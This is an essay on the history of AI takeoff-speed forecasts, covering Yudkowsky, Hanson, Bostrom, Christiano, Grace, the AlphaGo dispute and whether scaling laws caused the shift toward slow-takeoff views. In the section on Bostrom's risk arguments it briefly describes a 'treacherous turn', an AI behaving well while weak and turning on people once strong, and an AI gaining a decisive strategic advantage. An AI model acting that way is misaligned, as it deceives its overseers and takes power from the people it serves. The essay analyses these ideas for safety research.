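# Whether AI safety researchers came to expect a slow takeoff before or after the scaling-law evidence

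## Takeoff speeds and what each explanation predicts about dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. Around 2014, the best-known writers on the risks of advanced AI expected takeoff to begin with a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. By about 2020, many AI safety researchers instead expected gradual progress, though still very fast by historical standards. People usually attribute this change to studies of how past technologies improved and to *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas that give a language model's average prediction error from its size, data and computing power. This explanation implies that the evidence came before the change in expectations. Testing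 it requires a fixed definition of "slow takeoff" and a clear statement of the order of events each rival explanation predicts.

The starting point of a takeoff depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, sets the threshold at most economically valuable work, while the expert surveys it reviews ask about machines that outperform people at every task. The same course of events gives a longer takeoff under the lower threshold, because that threshold is reached earlier.

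Most takeoff stories run on *recursive self-improvement*: AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1959. Google DeepMind's researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), work through a simple version using a standard growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that research effort rises in step with A. Then

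dA/dt = k · A^(1 + λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and k is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A comes sooner than the last. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones, infinitely many of them, fit into the next 2.4 years. If β is larger than λ, each doubling takes longer than the last and the process peters out. The best data come from computer chess, where one estimate puts λ/β at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, a little on the petering-out side. For several other kinds of software the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model is crude: it leaves out the experiments that research needs, and it holds the supply of computers still.

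The equation gives a smooth curve for A whatever the value of λ/β. Much of the confusion over takeoff comes from missing that a person can believe fully in recursive self-improvement and still expect no break in the trend.

### Three questions inside "slow or fast"

People who say "slow" or "fast" may be talking about how long takeoff lasts, whether progress breaks from its earlier trend, or whether one project gets far ahead of all the others.

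Researchers describe the duration of takeoff on two scales that do not match. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, Bostrom's "slow" meant decades or centuries, "moderate" meant months or years, and "fast" meant minutes to days. In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). That is a little under 3 percent growth a year, while doubling in four years takes about 19 percent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval,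 and if it took a few years it would count as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Someone who predicted a "moderate" takeoff in 2014 and a "slow" one in 2018 may not have changed their mind.

Here are two invented paths for world output, starting at 100.

| End of year | Path A: output | Path A: growth | Path B: output | Path B: growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 116 | 10% | 106 | 3% |
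| 3 | 139 | 20% | 110 | 3% |
| 4 | 180 | 30% | 118 | 7% |
| 5 | 270 | 50% | 166 | 41% |
| 6 | 541 | 100% | 619 | 273% |

On both paths, year 6 is the first calendar year in which output doubles. Path A is a slow takeoff because output has already more than doubled over the four years from the end of year 1 to the end of year 5, from 105 to 270. Path B is a fast takeoff because output rises only from 103 to 166 over the same period. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, since otherwise every one-year doubling would count as the end of a four-year doubling. Output is also higher on path A in every year but the last, which is why "slow" misleads people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word sounds like a claim about calendar time, but a smooth takeoff could easily reach superintelligence sooner because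 useful AI is around earlier to help.

Whether progress breaks from its trend is a separate question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the usual definition of a *discontinuity* as a single advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would have predicted. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by one point a year and one invention added fifty points, that would be a fifty-year discontinuity.

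In Path B, an ordinary economy grows at 3 percent a year and includes an AI sector that starts at a two-hundred-thousandth of output and grows tenfold every year without ever leaving its trend. For years the sector is too small to notice in total output, and then it becomes much larger than the rest of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* likewise argues that AI can develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because AI may be only a small part of the economy until it is close to transforming it. Sarma and colleagues add that economic output might also fail to track AI progress because laboratories might make rapid gains internally before they deploy anything.

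The answer also depends on what goes on the horizontal axis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. The DeepMind researchers think there is a significant chance that ability would jump greatly within months if AI took over AI research, but research effort would have jumped too, so ability would still be on trend relative to effort. It also matters whether the vertical axis shows ability or its effects on society. In Alexander's example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, and the same growth rate produces a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15 and upends society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

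Distinguishing duration from trend-breaks also separates two claims that writers often treat as one. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from an "explosive aftermath" once AGI exists. A person can reject the first and accept the second. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff comes close to that position. As Alexander summarizes it in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to a face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

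The answers to the other two questions only partly settle whether one project gets far ahead. A sudden jump would probably give its inventor a commanding lead, but gradual progress may not keep the field bunched together. Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that it need not, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He might be right on path B, because if AI capacity grows tenfold a year, a project that is one year behind has a tenth of the leader's capacity even without a discontinuity.

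### What changed, and why the cause matters

Of the three questions, opinion moved most visibly between 2014 and 2020 on whether progress would break from its trend. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) showed that Bostrom's book relied on a sudden jump to support three claims. The first was that a single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. The second was that people could not learn to align AI (to make it pursue what they intend) by trial and error. The third was that an AI could make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably attempt this first and get caught. Adamczewski found that by early 2019, arguments that did not depend on a jump had become prominent. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts still argued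 that misaligned AI could deprive humanity of its future, even if progress was gradual.

The revision matters in practice because researchers plan around takeoff speed. Alexander argues that in a fast takeoff, all the alignment theory has to be ready beforehand, without the chance to test it on AIs slightly below human level. A slow takeoff allows time for those tests and for bringing governments along, so influence over policy matters more and getting every technical detail right in advance matters less. DeepMind's safety plan explicitly relies on continuous progress. Because its researchers do not expect large jumps, they can design safeguards for the abilities they see coming next and leave arbitrarily powerful AI for later.

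A plan like that depends on the reasons for the belief behind it, and different evidence would undermine each reason. If smooth scaling laws convinced people, a new model that landed far above the fitted curve should push them back toward expecting a jump. If a general argument about how technologies improve convinced them, they should be less troubled by one surprising model and more troubled by a flaw in the argument. And if nobody changed their mind, and the field's average opinion shifted only because people who had always expected gradual progress joined it, the shift is not a sign that evidence favored either view.

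The evidence that supports expecting a slow takeoff today does not show why researchers first came to expect one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* supports continuity with surveys of historical technologies and several studies finding that scores on broad AI tests rise predictably with computing power. Nearly all of that work dates from 2020 or later, with Christiano's 2018 essay as an exception. It gives researchers a reasonable basis for holding the view in 2025, but they may have been persuaded by this evidence or may have collected it after they already held the view.

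### Four explanations and the order each predicts

The simplest explanation is that researchers expected a jump, then changed their minds when they saw data that were more probable if progress was going to be gradual. This predicts that the data came before the change and that the same individuals held different views before and after seeing them. It also predicts that they mention the data when they explain their views, and that people who had not seen the data did not change theirs. Testing this requires a date for the data, which is hard to settle. OpenAI researchers published the best-known scaling laws in January 2020, but Hestness and colleagues had reported fairly smooth relationships of the same kind in 2017, for translation, language modeling and image classification.

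New arguments can also change minds without new facts. Fast-takeoff writers had long cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans as proof that a modest change in a brain can bring an enormous gain in power. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for technological skill, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness. After following Christiano's debate with the fast-takeoff theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Alexander was convinced that the analogy deserves little weight. If the wider change happened this way, views should have shifted soon after an essay or a round of conversations, whether or not new measurements had come out. The data that people later cited could have appeared after the shift.

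The balance of opinion may also have shifted because newcomers with different views joined the field. Imagine 20 researchers, 15 of whom expect a fast takeoff. Over a few years 40 more arrive, and 10 of those expect one. The share expecting a fast takeoff drops from 75 percent to 42 percent, though no one has changed their mind. A *composition change* like this should track the growth of the field rather than any particular publication, and veterans asked twice should give the same answer both times. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Adamczewski's essay suggested a variant, in which people who worried mainly about the misuse of AI surely existed in 2010 too, but the community may only now count them as members. In that case, the share could fall without anyone being new to the subject.

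The last explanation is that researchers may have known of results before publication, which could reconcile the first explanation with dates that seem to contradict it. A laboratory can watch its models improve smoothly for a year before it releases a paper, and its staff may tell friends. If so, views would change after the evidence was known privately but before it was published, and they would change first among people in or close to the laboratories. Private circulation is certainly normal in this field. Adamczewski finished the essay in February 2019, published it on 25 May, and thanked thirteen people for help with earlier versions. One reader guessed that it had been one of those Google documents that people had already discussed at length in private. But the essay is an argument rather than an experimental result. If results circulate early, arguments do too, so the private dates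 of both are uncertain.

New arguments and early knowledge of results are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because both predict that researchers changed their views before the data was published. Early knowledge is a poor explanation if people without access to a laboratory changed their views as early as insiders did, and it is ruled out if they did so before anyone had run the experiments.

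### What dates can settle

This depends partly on how much a given piece of evidence should have changed anyone's mind. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds of a belief by this ratio gives the updated odds. A researcher who gives slow takeoff a 20 percent chance has odds of 1 to 4, so an observation four times as probable under slow takeoff as under fast takeoff brings the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. One more year of AI progress without a big jump would be much weaker evidence, since even a fast takeoff comes after many quiet years. If such a year has a 95 percent chance under slow takeoff and a 90 percent chance under fast takeoff, the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, and the researcher moves from 20 percent to 21. Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, still gave fast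 takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander. To get from 20 percent to Christiano's two-thirds, the researcher would need evidence with a combined ratio of 8.

Even an observation that fits slow takeoff perfectly is therefore very weak evidence for it if the observation fits fast takeoff nearly as well. Data that arrived at the right time but had a likelihood ratio close to 1 may still have changed researchers' minds, but should not have changed them much.

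Dates can rule out the 2020 scaling results as the source of a researcher's view more easily than they can confirm that they were. If a researcher adopted the gradual view in 2021, the scaling results may have persuaded them, but the date would also fit if a colleague had persuaded them or if they had finally read an essay from 2018. If the researcher had already written in favor of gradual progress in 2018, the 2020 results cannot have produced that view, however often the researcher cites them later. The results may still have made the researcher more confident in the view or kept them from abandoning it.

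That verdict applies to individual researchers. A community changes its mind over years, so although results from 2020 came too late to persuade the first researchers who expected gradual progress, they could still have persuaded the rest.

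## Published positions on takeoff before 2018

For several weeks in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts fill more than half of their 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly). They debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to a reference page of the same name on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of this literature.

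Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. When Hanson wrote a post on that subject, Yudkowsky complained that its title should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson's position therefore differed somewhat from what Christiano later called slow takeoff, although the two positions share several arguments.

### The case for a jump

Yudkowsky gave many reasons to expect a sharp upward break in the growth of AI, and pointed out that they did not all have to be true. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of the 2008 posts, begins a list of five "sources of discontinuity". One is the cascade, in which one improvement makes the next possible. Yudkowsky guessed that when the ancestors of humans got better at modeling each other's minds, they also got better at modeling their own, and that these improvements led to others until, after only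 a few million years, human brains were "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains.

Yudkowsky gave much of his attention to recursive self-improvement. Computing power had been doubling about every eighteen months while chip designers' brains stayed the same. If computers did the research, he expected growth to be faster than any exponential. He compared the danger to a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron leads to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. Doubling at that rate takes more than 1,100 generations, but generations can be short enough for this to happen in a tenth of a second.

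In *Hard Takeoff*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky said that nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically. He still thought a soft takeoff unlikely, because diminishing returns would have to be exactly right for AI to pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole" without fizzling out or exploding. A commenter objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions should not call one range of speeds unlikely.

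The growth equation for AI software given earlier offers a rough check on the keyhole. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about seven and a half years when λ − β is 0.1, so that progress accelerates, and about fourteen years when λ − β is −0.1, so that progress slows. Neither looks much like an explosion or a fizzle, so the keyhole is wider than "exactly right" suggests. But if the first doubling takes a day, they take one week and two weeks. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how fast AI is already improving when it takes over the research, which the law of diminishing returns does not determine.

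Yudkowsky also argued that the gains would stay with one system. In 2008, AI programmers could get databases of raw examples, but hardly anyone reused what another program had learned. Even two copies of the same program that learned about apples separately would store the idea in different forms, and programs with different designs would have more trouble sharing what they learned. An AI could therefore rewrite its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another AI. AIs sophisticated enough to trade improvements would already understand AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected takeoff to have started by then. His description of the field was reasonable in 2008, but it is now outdated because developers routinely download and adapt trained networks.

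The debate volume reprints Yudkowsky's longest treatment of the subject, the 2013 technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". It treats takeoff as a question about returns on investment, namely how much additional intelligence a mind gets back from the work it puts into making better minds. Yudkowsky looked for the answer in brain size, thinking speed, population and the pressure of natural selection. He relied heavily on human evolution, in which selection kept improving brains, apparently without steep diminishing returns. He also warned against extending economic trends into a future where the researchers are no longer human, since all past trends came from a world with human researchers. The best-known case for a sudden takeoff was therefore based on evolution and general reasoning about feedback, and very little on how machine-learning systems improved.

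Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put similar considerations into a more neutral form. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases as a ratio:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom gave reasons why optimization power might surge or recalcitrance might drop near human level. Programmers might find one missing insight, an AI that had learned to read might absorb the whole internet, or success might attract money and researchers.

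In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaned toward an intelligence explosion, but he committed himself less than his reputation suggests. He described an AI leaping from below human level to far above it without stopping in between, but only if a single key insight had been holding everything back. He likewise thought a small team might make the last breakthrough if AI turned out to need only a few basic principles, and thought this less likely if it needed many carefully tuned parts. The book has no main scenario. Years later, two close readers could still disagree about whether Bostrom expected one hard mathematical step at the end or had used it only to illustrate how fast things could go. He committed himself more in his arguments about risk. Adamczewski showed that several of them depend on a sudden jump in capability.

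### The gradualists and their grounds

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he gave was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a better head start than almost anyone in history, but it never became unusually productive at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

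Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold the leader back, such as leaks and shared standards. Farming and industry had spread with much less inequality between competitors than the earliest forms of life, and Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools fed back only weakly into the brains of their users, so the case was weak evidence about an AI that could rewrite itself.

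Hanson had reached a gradual picture through economics before the debate. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models computers that start with the few jobs where they have the largest advantage and eventually do most jobs. Wages rise at first because the machines make human workers more productive, and can fall later as the machines replace them. This takeoff would still be fast in everyday terms. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected the economy to keep compounding with a much shorter doubling time, which could even count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test if the doubling time shortened suddenly enough. Hanson also expected engineers to copy human brains into software before anyone designed a comparable AI. Alexander remarks in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress in machine learning has made this look less likely.

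Yudkowsky had a good objection to relying on economic theory here. Some growth models treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. 100 ideas can be combined in threes in 161,700 ways, so there are soon far more ideas than people can explore. But any theory with more ideas than people would fit the historical data equally well, so the data cannot confirm the rest of the model or show what happens once the supply of researchers is no longer limited.

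Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about preventing suffering, is a rare example of someone who recorded changing his mind about takeoff. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he says he had long leaned toward Yudkowsky's view, partly out of respect for him and without thinking hard about the details. In early 2014 a friend pointed out that human-level minds need a great deal of computing power, and suggested that AI would advance slowly and spread through society. This argument and further reading led Tomasik to think a "soft takeoff" likely, about six years before the best-known scaling laws were published.

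Tomasik began the essay in May 2014 and kept revising it until January 2019, so parts of it may have been written after 2017. He had written his main section on intelligence explosions a few weeks before finding that Bostrom's book discussed much the same material and reached the opposite conclusion. In that section, he suggests that an AI's intelligence might grow at a constant rate, dI/dt = c, while people build it, and then exponentially, dI/dt = kI, once it improves itself. He then asks why the change should be so dramatic. He argues that improving something much less intelligent than yourself is usually easier than improving an equal, so progress should be easier now, while people much smarter than the machines are doing the work. He adds that an exponential with a small k can stay below a steep straight line for a long time.

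In replies to Bostrom that he added later, Tomasik argued that an AI would not suddenly learn to read the internet, because an AI that reads like a ten-year-old would have had a predecessor that reads like a six-year-old, and its owners would already have put that one to work. He wrote that a surge of funding might multiply the hardware by 50, but this would only turn one human-level AI into 50, and he expected the surge to come well before AI reached human level. Against the idea that one project could outrun everyone else, he borrowed a point from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, that the AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people and would do better to specialize and trade with them. Tomasik thought the strongest argument for a fast takeoff was that digital minds could run much faster than brains and copy themselves. He still expected AI to take years, if not decades,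 to go from human level to smarter than all of humanity.

In his own machine learning work, the data had mattered more than the algorithm, and he thought even the most groundbreaking advances might cut error rates only by about half. He also quoted Hanson's 2014 remark that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. These practitioners' impressions bear on whether a single idea can produce a jump, but neither man measured how performance changed as models grew.

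Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, dated 23 August, predicted that AI would speed up economic growth at least tenfold, push human wages very low, and let goals other than human ones shape the future. He thought none of these changes was likely to come "in discrete jumps". He expected wages to start falling, unequally, long before everyone became unemployable. He also argued that companies already pursue goals that no single person in them would choose, and he expected this to increase continuously with automation.

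Christiano's reasons came from economics, and he cited no machine-learning results. The world economy's doubling time had fallen from more than 1,500 years around ten thousand years ago to about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* also describes a simple version of recursive self-improvement, in which each gain takes half as long as the last and the rate of progress becomes infinite within a year. Christiano thought reality would be messier but that the basic conclusion was plausible, with diminishing returns setting in only far above human level. He also answered the objection that technology already helps people improve technology, so the acceleration should be visible by now. He replied that it was visible, except in the last 50 to 75 years.

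In 2014 Christiano already combined explosive growth with continuous change, the core of what he called slow takeoff four years later. He had not yet proposed the test based on output doublings. Tomasik also quotes him as saying that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" were unlikely to bring AI to superhuman levels. But the quotation is undated and Tomasik revised his essay for almost five years, so it is not evidence of what Christiano thought in 2014.

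In an online reading group on Bostrom's book in late 2014, Katja Grace wrote that technology almost always progresses fairly smoothly. She cited her 2013 study for Yudkowsky's institute, which looked at how fast algorithms had improved in six fields, including chess and Go. She thought brain emulation might be an exception, because engineers could copy a finished design without understanding it. But she found it odd that people also expected a jump from AI designed by humans, and for entirely different reasons. Another participant suggested code-breaking as a counterexample. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus had believed that breaking it would take about 2^128 steps, and an attacker did it in about 2^10. But the attack came within a year of the cipher's publication, before many people had tried to break it. Grace and Christiano had already started a list of exceptions to smooth progress,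 and AI Impacts began publishing case studies in 2015.

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (January 2015), Grace examined the claim that AI would pass almost instantly from ordinary human ability to Einstein's. People often supported this claim by noting that human brains differ little in size. Grace replied that this argument does not work in any straightforward way, though she allowed that a more careful reading of the evidence might make it work.

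| Writer | Dates | Main grounds | Use of AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2008–2014 | Economic history and growth theory | Personal experience as a researcher |
| Tomasik | From 2014 | General argument about computing power, complexity and competition | Personal experience, plus the small size of past advances |
| Christiano | 2014 | Economic history and growth theory | None |
| Grace | 2013–2015 | History of technology | Measured progress in chess, Go and other fields |

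None of the four people in the table had a scaling law. Grace came closest to using data on AI, but those data tracked how programs improved over the years. The four published positions also do not show how common the view was, since most of the writers' colleagues may have rejected it or never considered it.

### AlphaGo as a test case

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Yudkowsky thought the match supported his side of the 2008 debate, because one large insight had let a single group overtake everyone else's detailed work, which Hanson had doubted would happen. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Yudkowsky's essay on the match at length. DeepMind had already built a single program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without separate experts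 for each game, and AlphaGo used similar technology. Its developers kept one well-known search method but otherwise discarded most of the small refinements that had made earlier Go programs strong. As far as Yudkowsky knew, they had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go software.

Tomasik granted that a general tool can sometimes make many specialized ones obsolete at once. But hardly anyone had been competing to play Atari games well. DeepMind's program was below human level at Ms. Pac-Man, which Microsoft researchers beat in 2017 by concentrating on that one game, and it scored zero percent on Montezuma's Revenge until researchers added a form of curiosity. Go is also played in a tiny, fully visible world. A system working in the real world would still have to rely on other people's services, such as Google search with its huge stores of data.

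AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, without any human games, and within days became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. Yudkowsky saw it as another simple system that played better without human knowledge of Go. Hanson replied that one success in a narrow field is little evidence of how many different tools a general intelligence would need.

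The argument resumed in September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed takeoff at length in writing. Yudkowsky maintained that AlphaGo should have surprised someone with Christiano's views. Christiano replied that Go programs had gained about one "stone" (a fixed difference in playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the best programs of 2012 played at a strong amateur level. The AlphaGo of late 2015 was four or five stones better, with about one stone coming from more hardware. That improvement equals almost exactly four years of ordinary progress. DeepMind then reached superhuman strength by using far more computing power than any earlier Go project, and Christiano thought the resulting gains were fairly predictable.

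This works for the first AlphaGo, but much less well for its successor, AlphaGo Zero. Christiano first put AlphaGo Zero seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, with computing power explaining about three of them. He then recalculated the lead in Elo points, a rating scale based on game results. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made sixteen years of progress in about five, putting it eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware, and for self-play exaggerating differences at the top, Christiano settled on about ten years. By AI Impacts' definition that is a ten-year discontinuity, and computing power accounts for less than half of it on his figures.

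Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure of Go skill afterwards, to make the result look predictable. He considered going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years an enormous leap. Christiano replied that the graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. One of Alexander's readers later put the complaint more sharply, arguing that a smooth curve for AlphaGo may exist, but only for measurements taken inside DeepMind over a few years, and that everyone outside saw a sudden event.

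Their deeper disagreement was about which technologies AI resembles. Christiano thought jumps happen mainly where few people are trying. Go had attracted little investment, so a well-funded team could leap ahead, but once a technology matters economically, many firms work on it and few easy leaps remain. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors, cars or aircraft, and thought the atomic bomb was about the most extreme plausible case. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country already responsible for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be more like the first airplane, which either flies or doesn't. An almost complete AI might be worth very little, just as a car that drives itself in 99 percent of situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads. Investment in almost complete versions would then do little to make progress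 more gradual. Christiano pressed him for predictions about the period before AGI on which their views differed, and Yudkowsky had few to offer.

Before 2018, people in this dispute argued about AlphaGo more than any other machine-learning result, and if anything it favored Yudkowsky, though the gradualists could explain it. The gradualists' view did not depend on faith in larger models. Tomasik, who expected a soft takeoff, wrote after AlphaGo's victory that common sense and long-range planning were probably not problems that researchers could bypass "by scaling up deep reinforcement learning", the trial-and-error training behind DeepMind's game programs.

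## The 2018 essays by Paul Christiano and AI Impacts

AI Impacts published its page on the likelihood of a discontinuity on 23 February 2018, and Paul Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds appeared on his blog the next day. Both believed they were arguing against a common view. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a summary he posted to the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano wrote that many people in the AI safety community had "strongly opposing views". He could not find a version of the case for fast takeoff that made sense to him, and he posted partly to get someone to write one. AI Impacts noted that many thinkers disagreed with it, and referred to a "popular expectation of AI discontinuity". Neither measured how many people held the opposing view, but their remarks suggest that if the balance of opinion shifted, much of the shift came after February 2018.

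### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself. If many people are trying to build it, and the worse version is nearly as good, someone will get the worse version working first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Christiano therefore concluded that very powerful AI will already have transformed the world by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives. Growth cannot go from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without spending some time at 30 percent, and his test with the four-year doubling checks for that intermediate stage.

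Christiano expected the whole upheaval to take only a few years. When readers complained that "slow" was the wrong word, he added that he expected months rather than years between AI that beats people at everything and a "singularity". He did not think that interval mattered much for strategy, because if nobody had solved alignment by then, everyone would already be dead. He disagreed with believers in fast takeoff about the period before it. He pictured researchers handling the first AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while they pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which one project was about to overpower everyone else.

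Christiano cited the general history of technology as evidence. He thought the basic argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. That record was common knowledge, and the exception dates from 1945. He said he would be fairly convinced by arguments for fast takeoff if they were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for a jump in nuclear weapons. That is a demanding standard, because physicists knew before anyone built a bomb that fission releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical explosive, and nobody has a comparable calculation for intelligence.

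The history of invention supports the first premise better than the second. Many inventions had inferior forerunners, but that does not show that the forerunners had almost as much effect. Christiano defended the second premise mainly by answering its best-known counterexample.

### Chimpanzees and von Neumann

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and chimpanzees have almost no technology. If evolution had been optimizing for technological ability, this would suggest that tripling the size of a mind and adjusting it slightly can take it from useless to capable of taking over the planet. An AI slightly worse than AGI might then be like a chimpanzee, and Christiano accepted that takeoff would probably be fast in that case.

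He replied that natural selection favors individuals that survive and reproduce, and that the power of large groups of humans is close to an accidental side effect. Selection also does not favor traits that would help chimpanzees do science, even if science would eventually help their descendants. AI developers, by contrast, will make every weak system as useful as they can, so the AI that corresponds to a chimpanzee will be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

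He also put a limit on how much the comparison could prove, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce in their written debate. Let p be the probability, judged before looking at the apes, that evolution's different aims would produce a leap like this even if intelligence were an ordinary technology. The chance of seeing the leap is then at least p if AI is going to develop smoothly, and it is at most 1 if AI is going to jump. So the likelihood ratio in favor of a jump satisfies

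ratio ≤ 1/p

Someone who finds Christiano's story as likely as not can count the chimpanzees as at most 2 to 1 evidence for a jump, while someone who gives the story one chance in ten can count them as up to 10 to 1. The limit is valid, but it supports Christiano's case only for people who already find his story plausible.

Anatomists had measured ape brains in the nineteenth century, and biologists had understood for decades that natural selection does not plan ahead. Many readers had not considered how these findings were connected.

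A reader then raised a harder version of the objection, that people of average intelligence have brains about as large as the mathematician John von Neumann's but are far worse at inventing technology, even though evolution was working on the same species throughout. Christiano admitted that his reply was somewhat weaker here. He suggested that much of the variation among people comes from harmful mutations or uneven selection, which would have little bearing on AI. He also pointed out that computers had taken a long time to get from weak to the best human play at chess. They had crossed the human range faster in image classification and speech recognition, and he thought they might do so in language too.

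Christiano then looked for an analogy in running. In one half-marathon, finishing times had a standard deviation of more than 10 percent, so he treated a very exceptional runner as about 50 percent faster than an ordinary one. He listed successive increases of about 50 percent in the land speed record, from 40 miles per hour in 1898 to 450 in 1964, to see how long engineers take to make a gain of that size. The steps took between 1 and 29 years, which was faster than he had expected. The analogy therefore seemed to undermine his point, but he reported it anyway, remarking that the exercise was becoming a parody of itself. He guessed that variation among humans should shift anyone's odds of fast takeoff by at most a factor of 2. A shift of that full size would move a person from a one-third chance of fast takeoff to one half.

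The image and speech recognition results were from the 2010s, so Christiano did use recent AI evidence in this exchange. But he cited it to answer a commenter, and the speed at which AI had crossed the human range in those tasks, if anything, supported a fast takeoff.

### Self-improvement and the other routes to a jump

Christiano answers the argument from recursive self-improvement by applying his first premise again. He argues that a worse AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that improves itself quickly. In the discussion under his summary, defenders of this view added that the economy already contains the same loop, since more output pays for better technology, which raises output further. They saw AI research by AI as another such technology, which would continue the existing acceleration in growth. The evidence for the loop is the long history of economic growth that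 Christiano had used in 2014. A skeptical reader thought it would be strange if the benefits of self-improvement exactly matched an existing curve.

Another reader described how self-improvement could produce superintelligence abruptly even if the world passed Christiano's test. Suppose that building an AI as good as people at AI programming takes about as much further research as the field has already done, and that superintelligence follows within a month. If the economy grows at ten times the normal rate for four years, and AI research runs at ten times its normal level, the field does forty normal years of work in that time. The first four-year doubling would then end with superintelligence at most a month away. Christiano replied that doubling the total investment in AGI was quite unlikely to produce a superintelligence. The disagreement depends on how much work remained, and neither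 of them had data on that.

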